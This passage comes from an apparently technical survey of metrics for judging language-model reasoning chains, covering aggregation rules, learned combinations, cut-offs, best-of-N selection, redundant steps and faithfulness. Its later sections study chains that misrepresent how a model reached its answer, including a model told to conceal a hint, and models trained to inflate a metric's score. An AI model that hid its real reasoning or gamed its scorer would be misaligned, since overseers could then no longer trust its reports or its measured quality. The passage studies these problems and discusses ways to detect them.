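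Other comparisons also find small differences between the sensible rules. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean did slightly better than the minimum, and only the maximum did badly, since one excellent step doesn't show that the others are good. *Grounding the Score* (2026) reports that the geometric mean was the best or nearly the best of five rules for questions about images. Published comparisons sometimes use different rules for different scorers. For example, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for some scorers and the minimum for others, so its results depend on both the scorer and the rule.

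The minimum is the most useful rule for flagging single answers because it identifies the step a person should check. Like ROSCOE's worst-pair scores, it raises more false alarms in long chains, but separate cut-offs for short and long chains reduce this problem. The minimum and the geometric mean are safer than the product for choosing among solutions of different lengths. In an audit, the share of chains below a tested cut-off is easier to interpret than an average of averages.

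The minimum step score can be too strict for reasoning models, which often correct their mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the chains of nine open-weight models on problems that all nine could solve. They inserted a wrong step, a false fact or unrelated text, then let the model continue eight times. In most settings, the majority of the continuations reached the right answer for nearly every problem. Models recovered less often from early interruptions, and smaller models recovered less often than larger ones. A scorer that detected the inserted step would give all these chains a low minimum, including those that explicitly corrected it. The score of the last step, or a scorer that accounts for corrections, suits such chains better.

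### Combining different metrics

A suite such as ROSCOE produces many scores, and it isn't obvious how to weigh a low score for repetition against a high one for consistency. In *ReScorer* (2024), Mohta, de Silva and colleagues learned the weights from human judgements. They used logistic regression to turn 14 ROSCOE scores, x₁ to x₁₄, into one:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(-(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₄x₁₄)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the result is close to 1 for good explanations and close to 0 for bad ones. A score that is misleading in a particular field can get a small or negative weight. Mohta and colleagues needed this flexibility because repetition was often harmless in their explanations, which justified product classifications at Amazon. One satisfactory explanation was that a product listing mentioned only glue bars, not a glue gun. It got a poor repetition score because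 making this point required naming both items several times.

Annotators rated 2,962 explanations by Claude v1 and found only 52 bad ones, so the team added 5,924 artificial bad examples by attaching explanations to the wrong products. Half of these were easy, with explanations usually taken from a different classification task, and half were hard, with explanations taken from another product in the same task. The table gives Somers' D on the held-out fifth of the data.

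| Method | Human-rated only | With easy mismatches | With hard mismatches | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | -0.31 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Mean of the ROSCOE scores | 0.21 | -0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Best single ROSCOE score | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Claude v2 as judge | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| ReScorer | -0.11 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

Learned weights clearly beat a plain average of the ROSCOE scores, which did no better than chance on the full test. ReScorer's Somers' D was 0.59 higher than ROSCOE's and 0.07 higher than the judge's, differences that Mohta and colleagues describe as 59% and 7% improvements. They estimated that scoring a million explanations would cost 225 dollars with ROSCOE and 2,000 dollars with the judge, at the prices of the time.

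We can learn little about natural errors from this result, because about 99% of the bad examples were explanations paired with the wrong product. The model mostly learned to recognise those mismatches. On the human-rated explanations alone, its correlation was negative. Correlations on this subset are unreliable, since the test set had only about ten naturally bad explanations and even random scores reached -0.31. When the team trained only on human-rated explanations, the correlation on them rose to 0.22, about the same as the judge's, but the correlation on the full test fell to 0.19. Anyone who copies the method should collect enough real examples of the faults they want to find.

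*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, from July 2026, proposes a different combination called RAFS. It would multiply four weighted signals: how valid the steps are, how well they support the answer, how much repeated samples agree on the answer, and how much their reasoning agrees. If any signal were near zero, the score would be close to zero too. RAFS is so far only a design, and its main study has no results yet.

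### Setting a cut-off

A cut-off taken from a paper will often fail on new data. For example, a cut-off of about 0.95 for ROSCOE's Informativeness-Chain score worked on EntailmentBank but would have flagged nearly every sound chain in EQASC. Golovneva and colleagues found that a score's average and spread can change between datasets, even when the score separates sound from faulty chains well within each one.

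Moving the cut-off does not always solve the problem, because a scorer's ability to separate the two groups also varies. *TRIM* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B predicted whether final answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.84 on AIME competition problems, and with higher AUROCs on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

A user can set a local cut-off as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the chains that the metric will score in practice. If faults are rare, add extra low-scoring chains and correct for this by weighting. For example, after labelling half of the low-scoring chains and a tenth of the others, count each of the low-scoring ones twice and each of the others ten times.
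2. Have people mark each chain as sound or faulty without seeing its score. Have two people mark some of the same chains, to measure how often they agree.
3. Split the labelled chains at random into two halves, keeping all solutions to the same problem in the same half.
4. In one half, count the missed faults and false alarms at each possible cut-off.
5. Decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed fault, and choose the cut-off with the lowest total cost.
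6. Measure the miss rate and the false-alarm rate on the other half.
7. Repeat the test after any change to the problems, the model that writes the chains, the division into steps or the scorer.

The next table shows steps 4 and 5 for an invented set of 40 faulty and 160 sound chains. The metric flags every chain that scores below the cut-off. The last three columns give the total of false alarms and missed faults, with each missed fault counted as 1, 5 or 20 false alarms.

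| Cut-off | Faulty chains caught | Sound chains flagged | Cost, miss = 1 | Cost, miss = 5 | Cost, miss = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24 | 8 | 24 | 88 | 328 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 32 | 40 | 72 | 192 |
| 0.7 | 37 | 80 | 83 | 95 | 140 |

Each of the three cut-offs is best for one of the costs, so a paper cannot recommend a single cut-off to all its readers. The estimates are also rough. If a cut-off catches 80% of 40 faulty chains in the test half, the true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 92%.

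The proportion of flags that are correct also depends on how common faulty chains are. At a cut-off of 0.5, half of the flagged chains in the example are faulty. If only 5% of the chains were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, 1,000 chains would produce 40 correct flags and 190 false ones, so about one in six flagged chains would be faulty.

### Choosing among several solutions

When a model writes several reasoning chains for the same problem, a metric can select one. Prasad and colleagues tested both ROSCOE and ReCEval this way, with 20 chains per GSM8K problem. For ReCEval, they chose the chain with the best combined rank on ReCEval's scores.

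| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Single most likely chain | 17.3% |
| Best ROSCOE combination | 19.0% |
| ReCEval, informativeness | 18.7% |
| ReCEval, correctness | 19.6% |
| ReCEval, both | 20.5% |

The gain of 3.2 points shows that the scores contain some information about which chains are right. But the experiment does not compare the method with majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer and needs no metric.

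Choosing the chain that a recent process reward model scores highest does not reliably beat majority voting. Bao and colleagues give the following accuracies for one of their problem sets.

| Number of samples | Majority vote | Highest score from Skywork-o1-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
| 8 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
| 16 | 71.3 | 64.6 |
| 32 | 71.9 | 63.1 |
| 64 | 72.0 | 61.0 |

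With two samples, the scorer does better than voting, since a vote cannot settle a disagreement between two answers. With four or more, voting does better, and beyond 16 the scorer's choices get worse. On another set, the scorer kept improving as samples were added but reached 81.3%, compared with 90.0% for voting.

More samples help a perfect scorer. If each sample has a probability p of being right, N samples contain at least one right answer with probability 1 - (1 - p)^N, which is 97% for p = 0.3 and N = 10. An imperfect scorer sometimes gives a faulty chain a very high score, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. Suppose that 0.6% of all samples are faulty chains that outscore every sound one. The chance of drawing at least one of these faulty chains is 5% with 8 samples, 32% with 64 and 54% with 128. In a majority vote, each of them would count only once.

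*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states as a general rule that accuracy levels off or falls somewhere beyond 64 to 256 samples. With a weak scorer, it can fall with far fewer samples. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, an ordinary scorer built on a 1-billion-parameter model picked the right answer for 43.6% of GSM-Plus problems when choosing from 8 samples, but for only 29.5% when choosing from 128.

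A weighted vote combines the two methods. *SCAN* (2025) scores each chain by its lowest step score, then adds up the scores of all the chains that reach the same answer. The next table applies this rule to six invented solutions to the egg problem.

| Answer | Chain scores | Votes | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 dollars | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 18 dollars | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 24 dollars | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

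A majority vote would choose 16 dollars, and the highest single score would choose 24. Only the weighted vote would choose the right answer, 18 dollars. Weighted voting also did better than selecting the highest minimum in *SCAN*'s comparison. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) describes a variant that gives equal weight to an answer's frequency and the mean score of its chains.

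Score-weighted voting is usually only slightly more accurate than plain voting. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tested a scorer on medical questions with 64 samples from each of three models. Weighting the votes helped slightly, and how much depended on the model, but the scorer was not reliable enough to select a chain by itself. In *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026), score-weighted voting raised the accuracy of a small Qwen reasoning model from 86.7% to 90.0% on AIME 2025 problems, from 65.0% to 71.7% on another competition and from 68.1% to 69.2% on hard science questions. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain there is one problem. The scorer in this test uses the model's internal activations, which users of most commercial models cannot see.

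A scorer has the clearest advantage over majority voting when most samples make the same mistake. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) includes a pilot study with a small model on 77 questions from the American law school admission test. Using step scores to select the best of five chains answered 63.6% of the questions correctly, 7.8 percentage points more than majority voting. The net gain was six questions, all in logical reasoning and none in reading comprehension. When only the scorer succeeded, it had picked a minority answer whose chain examined each option more carefully.

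All these experiments count right answers, so they do not show that the selected chain is sound. A method that picked Chain C would get full credit.

### Valid steps that nobody needs

Scorers that check validity give high scores to steps that are true but useless. Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, measured this by adding such steps to 7,473 GSM8K solutions. The added steps exactly copied or paraphrased an existing step, split one step into several tiny ones, used circular reasoning, or stated something true but irrelevant. The table gives the percentage of added steps that each scorer accepted and, in the last column, the percentage of original human-written steps it accepted.

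| Scorer | Copy | Paraphrase | Tiny steps | Circular | Irrelevant | Original steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-34B | 78 | 73 | 76 | 38 | 3 | 91–96 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 86 | 89 | 82 | 91 | 85 | 87–93 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 84 | 89 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 95–96 |
| CAID | 0 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 16 | 48–58 |

The Qwen scorer and ThinkPRM score most of the added steps much like the originals. This is appropriate for a validity score, because the steps are valid, but a high score therefore does not show that a chain is concise. ReasonEval has a separate redundancy score but still accepted about three-quarters of the copies, paraphrases and tiny steps.

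CAID is Lee and Yu's own metric. It needs no training and uses two small off-the-shelf models to measure how similar a step is to the previous step, how similar it is to the question, how much information it carries for its length, and how much it changes the embedding of the text so far. CAID finds nearly all the copies and paraphrases, but it also flags about half of the human-written steps. It marks nearly all of those to be merged with a neighbouring step rather than deleted.

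To test whether the flagged steps were dispensable, Lee and Yu had a language model shorten reasoning chains written by Llama 3.1 8B and then answer from the shortened versions. On GSM8K, this cut tokens by 31% and lowered accuracy only from 82.0% to 81.1%. Deleting half of the steps at random lowered accuracy to 66.7%, but this comparison somewhat favours CAID, because the CAID version rewrites and merges steps while the random version only deletes them. A fairer comparison, which used the same rewriting but replaced CAID with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer, cut tokens by only 6%, with no loss of accuracy.

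Whether unnecessary steps matter depends on the purpose. They cost money and take time to read, and they can fill a training set with padding, but they are rarely a reason to reject an individual answer.

### Chains that do not reflect how the model reached the answer

A chain can pass every check on its text and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look for this by comparing the logical structure of a chain with the model's own predictions. A language model first lists which earlier steps each step logically needs. The team then measures two quantities from the token probabilities of the model that wrote the chain. D₂ is how much the needed steps help to predict the step, and D₁ is how much the remaining earlier steps add to that:

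unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

In the reference solution to the egg problem, the last step needs only the 9 from the step before it. If the model's prediction of that last step also depended heavily on the first step, D₁ would be high.

In one experiment, the team gave a Qwen model the answer it had already reached, told it that an expert thought the answer was correct, and instructed it not to mention the hint. Unfaithfulness in the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, from 2.9% to 6.2% on Omni-MATH and from 5.5% to 7.7% on questions that combine several facts. The measure therefore responds to hidden influence, but it may miss a memorised answer, because it divides up only the influence of earlier steps and a memorised answer can come straight from the problem.

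Unfaithfulness had no consistent relation to whether the answer was right. On the two maths sets it was slightly lower for wrong answers, and on the third set it was higher. Keeping only chains with right answers therefore does not select for faithful ones. Unfaithfulness in the answer step was more closely related to the model's uncertainty about the answer, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.80.

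The same study measured inefficiency, the share of a model's reliance on earlier steps that goes to steps off the path to the answer. Inefficiency also had no clear relation to correctness. When the team removed the off-path steps and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten tests.

Penalising unfaithful chains may not make models depend on them. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) tried this in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* and found that the models complied on the surface, but their answers often did not depend on the chain's content. A more direct check is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may not have used the chain, or it may have corrected the altered step, as the reasoning models did in the experiments by von Recum and colleagues.

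### Training a model to raise its score

Every metric measures the quality of reasoning imperfectly. Training a model to score higher on a metric reinforces whatever the metric rewards, including its mistakes. For example, the model can learn to restate the problem if the score favours text that resembles it, or to polish its writing if a judge is lenient towards polished text.

Choosing the highest-scoring chain from a large pool is a mild form of the same pressure, yet it lowered accuracy in some of the selection experiments. Training has a stronger effect because it changes the model so that it often produces chains with undeservedly high scores. A correlation with human judgement measured before training may then no longer hold, since the new chains differ from those in the test. This problem can't be detected from the score alone, because the score keeps rising.

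The main protection is evidence that is not used in training. Developers can regularly have people label a fresh sample of reasoning chains, then compare the labels with the scores. If the scores rise but the labels do not improve, the metric no longer measures what it was chosen to measure. A second metric can also help if it does not miss the same errors as the first.
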